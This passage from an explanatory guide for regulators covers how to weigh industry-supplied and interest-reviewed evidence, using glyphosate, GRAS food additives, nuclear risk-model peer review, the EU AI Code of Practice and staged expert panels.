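Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies assign these ratings to the studies in their own applications. Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data*, examined 349 study summaries for 60 substances. Companies had put 107 in the top category. Of these, 97 reported following GLP, 100 came from industry study reports, and the researchers could identify only one as academic research. Of the 35 summaries rated "not reliable", 30 described publications, though most of the 35 concerned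 a single chemical.

Critics say the method rewards compliance over sound design. The figures are consistent with that criticism but do not prove it, because some academic studies really are worse and the 60 substances were not a representative sample. The reasons companies gave for their ratings are stronger evidence, because companies mostly cited GLP and standard test guidelines, and many of their explanations were vague. An official given a Klimisch rating should ask for the reasons behind it and should not treat a badly written report as proof of a badly run experiment. The OECD, which issued the international GLP rules, has since developed guidance on using academic data in chemical assessments.

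### How the FDA re-analyses drug trials

The FDA does the most thorough routine checking. A company that wants to sell a new medicine submits its report with electronic data on each patient's treatment, test results and side effects. FDA statisticians rerun the main analysis and check whether the benefit holds under reasonable alternatives, such as different assumptions about patients who dropped out. Inspectors visit some trial sites and compare the data with patients' medical records.

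Access to patient-level records can expose a weakness in a trial and let outsiders find out how much it matters, as happened with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through individual patient files from a large safety trial by the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, and found apparent heart problems that were missing from the company's count. The FDA then required an independent reassessment, which researchers at Duke University carried out. Their results, published in 2013, were close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

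Re-analysis cannot recover measurements that nobody took, and it requires skilled staff and time. An agency that cannot re-analyze every study should start with the few that could change its decision.

### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the weedkiller that Monsanto, now part of Bayer, began selling as Roundup in 1974. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC's 17 experts found limited evidence that it causes cancer in people, sufficient evidence that it does so in animals, and strong evidence that it damages genetic material. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard, and all but one of the experts from EU member states agreed. People have offered four explanations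 for the disagreement between the agencies, some better than others.

The agencies used different evidence. IARC accepts only public government reports and studies that are published or accepted for publication. EFSA also had the companies' full study reports. Paskalev (2020), in *The Clash of Scientific Assessors*, counts five industry studies as pivotal to EFSA's conclusion, and three of the newer ones were unpublished and unavailable to IARC. However, *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a defence of the EU assessment, acknowledges that both agencies had the same studies of people. IARC judged those studies to be limited evidence of cancer, while the EU assessors found them contradictory. The unpublished reports therefore explain only part of the disagreement, mostly the part about animal evidence.

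A second explanation, that IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses risk, does not reconcile the two findings, because EFSA's 2015 conclusion was also about hazard. Hazard and risk do differ, since a hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, while the risk depends on how much of it people are exposed to. But the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which judges only hazard, also decided against classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. ECHA (2022) based its latest full opinion on a wide review of the evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Glyphosate ECHA classification* (2022), a statement by campaigners, objects that the evidence of cancer had grown stronger since 2015.

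Third, farmers spray products that contain glyphosate and other ingredients, some of them toxic. IARC considered both these products and pure glyphosate, whereas EFSA assessed only pure glyphosate. Paskalev argues that this made studies of farmers less useful to EFSA, because the other ingredients might have caused any cancers. IARC's experts had considered that possibility and decided that glyphosate itself was responsible. But *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, which reports the conclusions of a scientific workshop, finds that neither the mixtures nor the agencies' different mandates were a main reason they disagreed. IARC's finding on animals relied on experiments with pure glyphosate, so the mixtures cannot explain the disagreement about animals.

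The workshop put more weight on the fourth explanation, the statistical treatment of animal tumours. A 1983 mouse study shows how much this treatment can affect a finding. Bio/dynamics, a contract laboratory, fed glyphosate to male mice for Monsanto and found a few kidney tumours, which are rare in that strain. A pathologist working for Monsanto later re-examined the slides and reported a tumour in an untreated mouse too. A panel of pathologists then also counted that tumour.

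| Reading of the slides | No glyphosate | 1,000 ppm in food | 5,000 ppm | 30,000 ppm | Trend test | Top dose against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 | p = 0.019 | p = 0.12 |
| Second | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 | p = 0.065 | p = 0.32 |

Here p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if glyphosate had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. A pairwise test compares one treated group with the untreated mice. On the first reading, the trend is significant but the pairwise comparison is not. The second reading adds one tumour in an untreated mouse, which raises the trend's p-value above 0.05. The p-values in the table come from exact one-sided tests. IARC used an approximate trend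 test, which gives 0.034 for the second reading, so it still counted the trend as significant.

EFSA and the EPA discounted some positive trends in the glyphosate studies partly because the pairwise comparisons were not significant. The workshop report objects that the EPA's own cancer guidelines treat significance in either the trend test or the pairwise test as enough to rule out chance. Requiring both makes it easier to miss a real effect. In the mouse study, where the untreated group had no tumours, five of the 50 mice on the top dose would have had to develop one for the pairwise p-value to fall below 0.05.

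Defenders of the EU position have a better argument than the pairwise tests. They say that most results in the larger set of studies were negative, and that the positive ones were inconsistent between sexes and between studies and appeared only at very high doses. Chance is a serious concern when researchers test many tumour types. With 20 types in each sex, about two of the 40 results could have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone, though usually fewer for rare tumours. The most useful next step after a suspicious trend is to look for the same tumour in other studies, which is easier with the companies' full reports.

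### Which studies should count

The argument for IARC's rule is that any scientist can check the evidence behind its conclusion. Critics reply that the rule leaves out relevant data, and that journals prefer studies that find an effect. They point to the Agricultural Health Study, which has followed almost 90,000 people in US farming. Its newer results showed no clear link between glyphosate and cancer, but they were still unpublished in 2015, so IARC's experts did not consider them. Aaron Blair, who chaired the expert group, was one of the study's researchers and reportedly knew of the results. IARC has rejected the resulting allegations as false or misleading. Paskalev doubts that the new data would have changed the outcome, because IARC already accepted that this study showed no significant association.

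The case for EFSA's rule is that companies should pay to test their own products, and that their full reports include details on individual animals that journal articles leave out and negative results that journals might never print. Critics reply that outsiders could not check three of the studies EFSA relied on most. Partly for that reason, Christopher Portier and about 100 other scientists asked the European Commission to disregard EFSA's assessment. They argued that following GLP and test guidelines does not guarantee a valid design or sound statistics. Large parts of the draft assessment that German officials prepared for EFSA also appeared to be copied from Monsanto's application. Paskalev thinks the rules would have led EFSA to the same conclusion anyway, but such copying makes it hard to show that officials did their own analysis.

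Excluding unpublished studies discards useful data, but accepting them in secret removes an important check on the companies. An agency can avoid most of this trouble by accepting company studies on condition that it publishes them.

The EU adopted a transparency regulation in 2019 and began applying it in March 2021. Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of studies for an application before the work starts. EFSA can treat an application as invalid if it omits a notified study without a good explanation. EFSA also publishes the studies it receives, except for details that qualify as confidential, and asks the public whether other relevant data exist. In exceptional cases, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study to verify disputed evidence.

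The notification rule addresses the fifth question, because a company can no longer quietly drop a study that went badly. But the duty covers studies that a company commissions to support an application, so early in-house experiments may not be covered. Companies also still choose and pay the laboratories, which ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of current regulation, says creates inherent bias. The new duties did not apply to the latest renewal of glyphosate, because the companies had applied before March 2021.

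### Glyphosate in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, published a peer-reviewed study of 1,020 rats. The rats were exposed to pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products for two years, starting before birth. The researchers reported increases in several kinds of tumour, including leukaemia, even in animals given the lowest daily dose, which matched the amount the EU considers acceptable for people. Bayer disputes the findings.

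European regulators put this published study through much the same checks as an unpublished one. Germany's risk-assessment institute, BfR, asked for the raw data and for a proper comparison with tumour rates in earlier untreated rats, in *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer*. EFSA and ECHA sent the researchers written questions and met them in December 2025, according to EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026). Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that ECHA's committee decided on 8 September 2026 that the study did not change its 2022 conclusion. The committee's full reasons were due within a few months.

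EFSA then had six months to assess what the study means for actual exposure, according to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*. The EU's approval of glyphosate runs until December 2033, but the Commission has said it would act immediately to amend or withdraw the approval if either agency found that glyphosate no longer met the criteria.

In the United States, the EPA published a new literature search on glyphosate in August 2026 and planned to finish an updated risk assessment late in the year (National Law Review, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*, 2026). In September, the EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services announced a wider review (Gillam, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*, 2026). A federal health institute released three more documents in November, but *Glyphosate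 Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) argues that they contain no new data. A toxicologist who served on a UN panel on glyphosate called the overall picture "messy" in *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026), and that is still a fair description.

### A checklist for the 1983 mouse study

The mouse study is good practice because experts have disagreed about it for four decades. The EPA first took it as a sign that glyphosate might cause cancer. After exchanges with Monsanto, the agency accepted that the result was unclear and asked for a repeat. Monsanto resisted, and by 1991 the EPA had dropped the request.

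| Question | Answer for this study | What an official should do |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it, and who paid? | Bio/dynamics, for Monsanto | Note that the first count went against the sponsor's interest and the later control tumour favoured it |
| Did the researchers fix a protocol? | No public register of such studies existed | Ask Bayer for the protocol and any changes; until they arrive, treat the kidney tumours as one of many outcomes |
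| Can others redo the analysis? | Largely: the tumour counts are public and several pathologists have read the slides | Run the tests with and without the disputed tumour, and report both results |
| Did inspectors audit the work? | The EPA's GLP rules came too late to govern it | Ask for the laboratory records, without assuming that the work was poor |
| Did the sponsor submit every study? | Monsanto never did the repeat the EPA wanted, but other companies later submitted mouse studies | Look for the same tumour in those studies |
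| Does it answer the question? | It tested pure glyphosate at up to 3% of the diet | Use it as evidence on hazard; it reveals little about sprayed products or traces in food |
| How much should it count? | It gives a weak signal that depends on one tumour and the choice of test | Include it with the other animal studies, but do not base a finding on it alone |

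## Use evidence reviewed by interested parties

Officials will also receive evidence that someone with a stake in the answer has already reviewed. The reviewers may be a panel hired by the manufacturer, engineers from other companies in the same industry, or organisations that answered a public consultation. Two US systems, one for food ingredients and one for nuclear plants, suggest that whether such a review is worth a great deal or almost nothing depends mostly on the rules that govern the reviewers.

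### What interested reviewers can and cannot add

People who work with a technology know things that outside scientists may not. A plant operator can point out that starting a backup pump by hand takes 20 minutes, when the safety analysis assumes five. Opponents also have a reason to hunt for mistakes. The manufacturers who sued over titanium dioxide exposed an omission that an expert committee had missed. But rival companies have little reason to attack a lenient assumption that benefits all of them.

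Adding more interested reviewers does not make a review independent. This is partly why the Office of Management and Budget does not accept a public comment period as peer review. The office also notes that some experts, especially the most knowledgeable, may never comment. It warns against treating a balance of interests as a balance of scientific views. For example, an agency could appoint one toxicologist from industry and one from a campaign group and still have nobody who can check the statistics.

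Comments are more useful as material for independent reviewers. For the most influential assessments, agencies must give the reviewers comments that raise significant scientific issues, early enough for the reviewers to consider them.

How much reviewers' independence matters also depends on when they are consulted. TERA's *Description of Peer Input, Consultation and Review*, by a group that organises expert reviews for agencies and companies, separates early "peer input" from the final review. Independence matters less at the early stage, when scientists from interested groups can supply missing data and identify problems, but it is essential in a review of the nearly finished document. An official who hears that "stakeholders reviewed" a report should therefore ask whether they helped to plan it or judged its conclusions.

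### How a food company clears its own ingredient

Since 1958, food additives have needed FDA approval before use, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. This exemption, known as GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"), covers new ingredients as well as familiar ones such as salt.

A company that wants to use the exemption decides for itself whether its ingredient qualifies. The written standard is demanding. FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS) Notification Program* explains that a company relying on scientific studies needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as approval of a food additive would require. The evidence must ordinarily be published, and unpublished data can only corroborate it.

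The company then chooses one of its employees, a consultant or a panel of experts to judge the evidence. It can start selling whether or not it notifies the FDA of the conclusion. If notified, the FDA may reply that it has no questions or that the company has not shown an adequate basis for its conclusion. A company that expects an unfavorable reply can ask the agency to stop evaluating its notice. As of 2013, companies had withdrawn about 15% of notices.

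Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined who made these decisions. They went through all 451 notices that companies had voluntarily submitted between 1997 and 2012:

| Who decided that the ingredient was safe | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
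| A panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant | 290 | 64.3% |
| A standing panel chosen by a third party | 0 | 0% |

The 290 panels had 3.5 members on average. One person sat on 128 of them (44.1%), and at least one of the ten busiest experts sat on 225 (77.6%).

None of this proves that any ingredient was unsafe. Neltner and his co-authors did not assess the individual decisions, and they acknowledge that someone with a conflict of interest can still judge honestly. They also had no comparable data on ingredients that companies never reported. Some of the same researchers had earlier estimated that there were about 1,000 of these.

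The unreported decisions are the bigger problem, because the FDA may learn about an ingredient only after people get sick. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people who drank caffeinated alcohol, the agency asked four manufacturers whether they had concluded that this use of caffeine was GRAS, and none had. Neltner and Maffini's *Broken GRAS* cites a later case in which tara flour in a frozen meal sickened hundreds of people.

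The FDA's advice on choosing panels is sensible but optional. *Best Practices for Convening a GRAS Panel* (2022) recommends that companies keep their own employees and lawyers off panels and record how they handled conflicts of interest. It also explains that a panel's opinion is useful only as a sample of wider scientific opinion. If scientists still disagree about a substance's safety, a few experts who agree with the company cannot establish that it is generally recognised as safe (GRAS). Neltner and Maffini praise the advice but fear it will backfire, because a company can avoid these steps by using an employee or a consultant instead of a panel. They give no evidence that companies have done so.

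### What the 2026 proposal would change

On 11 August 2026, the FDA proposed to make notification mandatory, with some exceptions. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a company would have to notify the agency before selling a new ingredient it had judged to be GRAS. The FDA would take up to 45 days to decide whether the notice was complete enough to file, then 180 days to evaluate it, with two possible extensions of 90 days each. Withdrawing a notice would no longer satisfy the requirement.

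The company could sell the ingredient throughout, because the FDA accepts that it has no power to require approval. The agency also doesn't claim that failing to notify would by itself make a food illegal. It would treat the failure as a reason to look at the ingredient sooner, which is a weak deterrent for a company the FDA doesn't know about.

For ingredients already on sale, companies would need to submit only a short filing that names the substance and its uses and shows that it was on the market. They would not have to explain why they consider the ingredient safe. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, called the proposal an important step but objected that the FDA would still lack full information about the chemicals already in food.

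The comment period runs until 9 December 2026, and a final rule would give companies more than a year and a half to start sending full notices. The rule may not survive that long, because Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a significant legal challenge, partly over what the FDA wrote about its powers in 2016.

New York's legislature went further and passed a bill requiring companies to report the basis for their GRAS conclusions to the state, which would have published the reports. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November, citing the cost and the federal proposal among her reasons, according to Keller and Heckman's *Governor Hochul Vetoes New York GRAS Disclosure Bill* (2026). In Congress, the Democrats' midterm victory has revived interest in reform. Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026) reports that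 CSPI wants the FDA to review every new food chemical before sale, while a supplement trade association prefers a public registry that leaves the decision with companies.

Neither the FDA's proposal nor the registry would change who picks the reviewers.

### How nuclear engineers review each other's risk models

A probabilistic risk assessment is a model of how a nuclear plant could suffer a serious accident and how likely each route is. Suppose a plant loses outside power about three times a century. Each of its two emergency generators fails one time in 50, and when both are out, the remaining cooling fails one time in 20. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by this route is:

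0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0000006

But both generators might run on the same bad fuel. If shared causes like this raise the chance of losing both from one in 2,500 to one in 500, the risk is five times as high. A real model has thousands of such inputs, and a regulator would need a long time to check them all.

Plant owners use these models to support requests to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such as permission to keep a pump out of service longer for repairs. Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes one way to show that a model is good enough.

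1. Engineers build the model to a published standard from two professional societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. The standard contains hundreds of specific requirements, including that the model account for failures with a shared cause.
2. A team of specialists, typically from other utilities and consulting firms, compares the model with the standard. An industry group usually organises the review. Team members cannot have worked on the model.
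3. The team decides whether the model meets each requirement, and for many requirements, at what level of detail. It also writes down the problems it finds. A "finding" is a problem that the plant needs to fix for the model to be technically adequate, while a "suggestion" is an optional improvement.
4. The plant corrects the model and documents what it did. A separate group of qualified reviewers can then close a finding if it agrees that the correction works. If the plant adopted a new method to fix the problem, that part of the model needs another peer review.
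5. The plant submits its request to the NRC and explains how any findings that are still open affect it.

The NRC benefits because it does not have to repeat the whole review. The current version of its guide, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), lets staff concentrate on the key assumptions and the areas that worried the peer reviewers. Staff can still ask for more information or refuse the request. The NRC can also compare the owner's results with its own simpler risk models of US plants.

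The reviewers still come largely from the industry, and a utility that sends an engineer to criticise another utility's model this year may have its own model reviewed by that utility next year. If everyone in the field shares a mistaken assumption, the review team may not flag it, and the NRC's staff will have one less reason to look. Closing findings also leaves outsiders with less to examine, since plants generally do not have to include closed findings in their applications.

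On the other hand, nuclear companies have an unusual incentive to be strict with each other, because a serious accident at one plant could shut down the others. A food company has less to lose if a competitor's ingredient turns out to be harmful. The NRC also oversees fewer than 100 operating power reactors, while Neltner and colleagues estimate that US law allows more than 10,000 additives in food. The FDA could not supervise each additive as closely.

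### Six conditions to check

The comparison suggests six things to ask about any review by interested parties.

| Condition | Food ingredients | Nuclear risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a public standard? | A broad legal test, with much left to the company's judgement | Detailed requirements that reviewers check one by one |
| Who selects the reviewers? | The company or its consultant | Usually an industry group, excluding anyone who worked on the model |
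| Do reviewers write down their findings? | Not necessarily | Yes, and they separate required fixes from suggestions |
| Must the company respond? | No | It must resolve each finding or explain to the NRC why the finding does not undermine the request |
| Does the regulator hear about it? | Only if the company chooses; the 2026 proposal would generally require notice | Yes, when the plant uses the model to support a request |
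| Can the regulator reopen the question? | Yes, once it learns of the ingredient | Yes, with access to the plant and its own models |

Notice to the regulator and the power to reopen matter most, because without them nobody outside the company can find out whether the other conditions hold. Written findings come next, because they let an official see what the reviewers disliked, which is often more informative than their overall verdict. If a favourable report contains no criticisms, the official should call the reviewers.

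An official can make up for some missing conditions. If a company chose its own panel, the official can send the same evidence and questions to two specialists the company did not choose. If there is no standard, the official can at least ask the reviewers what would have made them reject the evidence.

### Are there enough independent experts?

Companies often answer that they have to use the same reviewers because so few people are qualified. James Heimbach, who has convened food panels for decades, said in KQED's *How the Food Industry Relies on Scientists With Big Tobacco Ties* that organisers return to the same experts because of their reputations and credentials. Steve Morris, an official at the Government Accountability Office, told the Center for Public Integrity that the repetition worried him but agreed that it was "not a large universe of people". The FDA also acknowledges that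 qualified and available experts can be hard to find.

Neltner and colleagues consider a shortage of experts unlikely because several universities teach toxicology and a professional body had certified 1,200 food scientists. This argument is weak, since many certified food scientists could not judge a cancer study. Their data on panel membership provide a better argument. Of the 216 people who served on the panels, the ten busiest filled 433 of the 1,004 seats, while the other 206 averaged fewer than three each. Companies evidently found many of these people acceptable but rarely asked them back. The data therefore show that organisers could have rotated reviewers more, but since most of the 216 were consultants, they do not show that plenty of experts have no industry ties.

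In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, an industry critic of the study replied that its authors should be pleased to see the busiest panellist involved, a former editor of a respected toxicology journal. This panellist may well have been excellent, but if panels are meant to represent the scientific community, as the FDA says, they are a poor sample of it when the same person sits on 44% of them.

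A real shortage of independent experts justifies using experts with conflicts of interest, but it does not require giving them control. The FDA suggests that a company employee with rare knowledge could brief a panel without helping to write its opinion. A committee of the Institute of Medicine recommended that groups writing medical guidelines have a chair with no conflict, keep conflicted members to a small minority and disclose their interests. An agency could apply the same limits to a panel on AI, where many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them.

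### How the EU drafted its AI code with developers

In AI, interested parties help write the standards as well as review the evidence. The most important example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety, and the Code sets out how they can do so. Signing is voluntary, but a company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

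The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the Code to developers, academics, campaign groups and others, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each and finished in July 2025, about two months late. The Commission and the member states then endorsed the Code.

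Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that criticised the glyphosate assessment, complained that this gave developers better access than other participants. Separate meetings are defensible if the chairs need to know whether a test is feasible, but then the public needs a record of what the companies asked for and what they got.

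The first draft of the Code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that signatories would have to assess. The final Code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, but they have more discretion over those. There may be good scientific reasons for the shorter list, but a reader of the final text cannot tell whether the chairs acted on such reasons or on objections from companies.

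The Code does fairly well against the six conditions. Its text is public, and the AI Office chose the chairs. Signatories must report to the office on their models, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand information, conduct its own model evaluations and impose fines. The Code is weaker on written findings and responses, because new drafts came with short explanations rather than an answer to each major objection.

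The Code is also much less specific than the nuclear standard. Each company sets many of its own criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow the Code and reach different conclusions about similar models. The AI Office can ask a company to justify its criteria, but it has nothing like the nuclear standard's hundreds of requirements to check them against.

This is partly because the field is new, and nuclear regulators have a way to deal with that. Reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water have much less operating history, so the NRC issued a guide for them for trial use in 2022. It released a revision in August 2026, again for trial use (NRC, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, 2026). When the NRC accepts an industry standard, it also lists the requirements it would change or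 clarify. An AI regulator could do both with a code that developers helped write.

Until then, an official can treat a signature on the Code as evidence that a company has promised to follow certain procedures, but not that it has followed them. Even a company that followed them could release a model with a dangerous capability if its tests were too weak to find it.

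## Set up an expert panel in stages

If an agency still can't tell whether a study is sound after every interested party has commented, it can ask experts of its own choosing. The cheapest way to do this takes a few weeks, while the most expensive can take two years and cost more than a million dollars. The agency should choose based on how much the experts' answer could change its decision and how soon it has to decide.

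### Four kinds of expert review

In a letter review, the agency sends a document and a charge to a few specialists, who reply separately in writing. This suits a single study or a narrow technical question. The reviewers never meet, so they can't defer to a famous colleague, but two of them may disagree on the main point without finding out why.

A standing committee costs more to maintain but can start quickly because it already has members, staff and rules. EPA (2024) used its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, which it established in 2016 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, to review its work on formaldehyde. No permanent committee has a specialist in everything, so the agency asked for nominations of extra reviewers for that review only.

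An agency can instead recruit an ad hoc panel for one question. This matches the experts most closely to the problem, but recruitment can take months, and whoever picks the members has a lot of influence over the result. In the United States, a group that advises a federal agency generally comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, so the agency must publish a charter, balance the membership fairly, announce meetings and open them to the public, and make the group's documents available. The law covers advice from groups, so it does not usually apply to a letter review in which each expert answers alone.

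The most expensive option is a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private non-profit body that advises the US government. The Academies appoint a committee to write a report, and other experts review it before publication. The agency pays for the study but does not run it. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical companies, points to a 1997 law that lets an agency use the Academies' advice only if it results from their independent judgement.

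An agency that must judge an AI model before its release will rarely have a year to spare. It would do better with a standing committee whose members have already passed conflict-of-interest and security checks, and a list of specialists it can add at short notice.

### The steps of a staged panel

An agency can divide any panel's work into steps, each of which guards against a particular way that expert advice goes wrong.

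1. Write the charge. A vague question gets a vague answer, and a loaded one gets the answer the agency wanted. "Is this model safe?" invites the reviewers to make policy. They can answer "Could the company's test have detected a doubling in novices' success rate?" from the evidence.
2. Select and clear the reviewers. The agency lists the specialities that the charge requires, invites nominations, and asks candidates about their income, employers and public statements on the subject. This guards against a panel whose verdict anyone could have predicted from its membership.
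3. Collect independent judgements. Each reviewer answers the charge in writing, with a confidence rating, before seeing anyone else's answers. Otherwise the group may simply follow its most senior member. The earlier estimate that three reviewers would together find about two-thirds of a paper's errors also assumes that they work independently.
4. Hold a moderated exchange. The reviewers read each other's answers and discuss the differences, with a moderator who has no stake in the outcome, and then answer the charge again. If one of them has misread a table, this is the best chance to discover it. Without an exchange, the agency might average a sound answer with a mistaken one.
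5. Record dissent. The final report gives the minority's view and its reasons alongside the majority's. A panel that has to agree on every word may settle on language that hides a serious disagreement.
6. Publish the agency's response. The agency goes through the reviewers' main points and explains which it accepts. This makes it harder to pay for a review and then ignore it.
7. Review again if the conclusions change. Reviewers who approved one calculation have not approved its replacement, which was the complaint about the EPA's handling of formaldehyde in 2025. If only one part has changed, two or three reviewers may be enough.

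For the second step, US agencies can follow the selection policies of the National Academy of Sciences. In its bulletin (Federal Register, 2005), the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to adopt or adapt them. The policies treat a financial interest differently from a strong opinion. A toxicologist who owns shares in the manufacturer should normally stay off the panel. One who has argued for years that the product is dangerous may be able to serve if the panel also includes people who disagree.

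Agencies tend to underestimate the first step, writing the charge. The American Chemistry Council quotes the EPA's *Peer Review Handbook* (2015) on the importance of a careful charge to a review's success, then accuses the agency of trying to narrow the questions for an Academies review. The council represents companies with money at stake, but the objection is reasonable in principle. If reviewers may comment only on whether an assessment followed its own method, they cannot object that the method was wrong.

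A document's authors often know its weak points best. TERA, a group that organises expert reviews, generally prepares the charge in consultation with the sponsors and authors to cover all the significant issues. This is practical, but it also gives the sponsor a chance to steer reviewers away from an embarrassing question. Two inexpensive precautions are to publish the draft charge for comment and to end it by asking reviewers what else the agency should have asked.

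### A three-round review in one week

The practice of having experts answer separately and then exchange views comes from the Delphi method, which RAND, a US research organisation, developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. In a typical version, experts answer a questionnaire, see how the others answered, and then answer again. This can take months, which is a problem when an agency must decide quickly.

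SciPinion, a company that runs online expert panels, has tried to do it in a week. Hays, Carneal and Kirman presented the pilot, *Use of a 3-Round Modified Delphi Process to Support Rapid Peer Review*, at the Peer Review Congress, a conference for research on how journals work. In January 2025 the company put out a call for reviewers that gave the general topic and the expertise required but not the manuscript, so anyone hoping to praise or discredit a particular paper would have had trouble volunteering for it. Within 24 hours, 152 scientists applied, and the company's software picked five based on their years of experience, their publications and how often those publications used relevant keywords. The five had worked for 37 years on average, and SciPinion offered $250 for the job.

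The reviewers did not know who the others were. In the first round each worked alone, answering structured questions and rating their confidence in parts of the manuscript from 0 to 10. In the second round they read each other's answers and left 13 comments. In the third they revised their own answers as they wished.

| Measure | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the manuscript (0 to 10) | 4.2 | 3.8 |
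| Standard deviation of the scores | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Consensus score | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The consensus score is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the group splits evenly between the two ends of the scale. The reviewers rated the study 3.0 out of 10 on average as a basis for health agencies' decisions.

All three rounds were over within a week of the panel's selection, so the pilot shows that a review like this can be fast. It shows very little else, because it used one manuscript and no comparison group, and nobody knew how many errors the reviewers should have found. If each reviewer gave a single overall score, one of the five could have produced the drop from 4.2 to 3.8 by lowering a score by two points. The rise in consensus could mean that the discussion cleared up mistakes, or that someone gave in without being persuaded.

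SciPinion also paid for the pilot, and all three authors work there. They reported no conflicts of interest, though a company that offers this kind of review has an interest in showing that it works. A better test would be to plant errors in several manuscripts, as the *BMJ* researchers did, and compare three-round panels with ordinary letter reviews. Until someone does this, an agency can reasonably copy the design for urgent work, but it should not treat close agreement among five people as evidence that they are right.

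### How the fluoride report changed under review

The National Toxicology Program, a US government programme that assesses toxic substances, spent years examining whether fluoride harms children's brains. Public water systems add fluoride to prevent tooth decay, and the federal government recommends a concentration of 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L). According to Taylor (2024), the topic was nominated to the programme in 2015. A first review, in 2016, covered only animal studies and found low to moderate evidence of harm to learning and memory. The programme then began a second review that included studies of people.

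In the first draft, in September 2019, the programme concluded that fluoride is "presumed" to be a hazard to children's cognitive development, its second-strongest category. The programme sent the draft to the National Academies, whose committee decided in 2020 that the analysis did not adequately support that conclusion. One of its concerns was statistical. Some studies had recruited children from a few communities, and children in the same community have much in common besides their water. An analysis that treats them as unrelated individuals will make the result look more certain than it is.

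The programme revised the draft in September 2020 but kept the conclusion. In the *Review of the Revised NTP Monograph* (2021), the National Academies committee assessed the programme's replies on methods, animal evidence, human evidence and communication, and was still dissatisfied. As quoted in the National Toxicology Program's *NTP Response to the Review of the Revised NTP Monograph*, the committee said the report seemed to contain "a wealth of evidence" for its main conclusion but did not argue for it convincingly. The committee also wanted the report to state clearly that it could not support conclusions about exposures as low as those from fluoridated water.

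This time the programme dropped the hazard category from its conclusion and turned the report into an account of the state of the science, with a confidence rating for each finding. It also took out a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and published it separately in January 2025. The programme was ready to release the report in May 2022, but officials elsewhere in the health department objected. The report then went to more outside experts, organised by the programme's scientific advisory board, which met in May 2023.

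The National Toxicology Program's *NTP monograph on the state of the science concerning fluoride exposure* (2024) was finally published in August 2024. It finds, with moderate confidence, that higher exposures, such as drinking water with more than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride, are consistently associated with lower IQ in children. It concludes that more research is needed on lower exposures.

Supporters of fluoridation see the report's history as an embarrassment. *Troubled Government Report Finally Sees the Light of Day*, from the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, describes it as two drafts and two rejections. The American Dental Association still endorses fluoridation as safe, and ADA News' *National Toxicology Program releases fluoride exposure monograph* stresses that the finding concerns water with more than twice the recommended amount of fluoride.

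The report's defenders can answer that the Academies asked for a better argument but never said the association was false, and that the association remained after every round of review. Of the 19 studies the programme rated as high quality, 18 found lower IQ in children with more fluoride exposure. The critics' best reply is that the Academies, the report's harshest reviewers, never reviewed the final version to judge whether the changes were enough.

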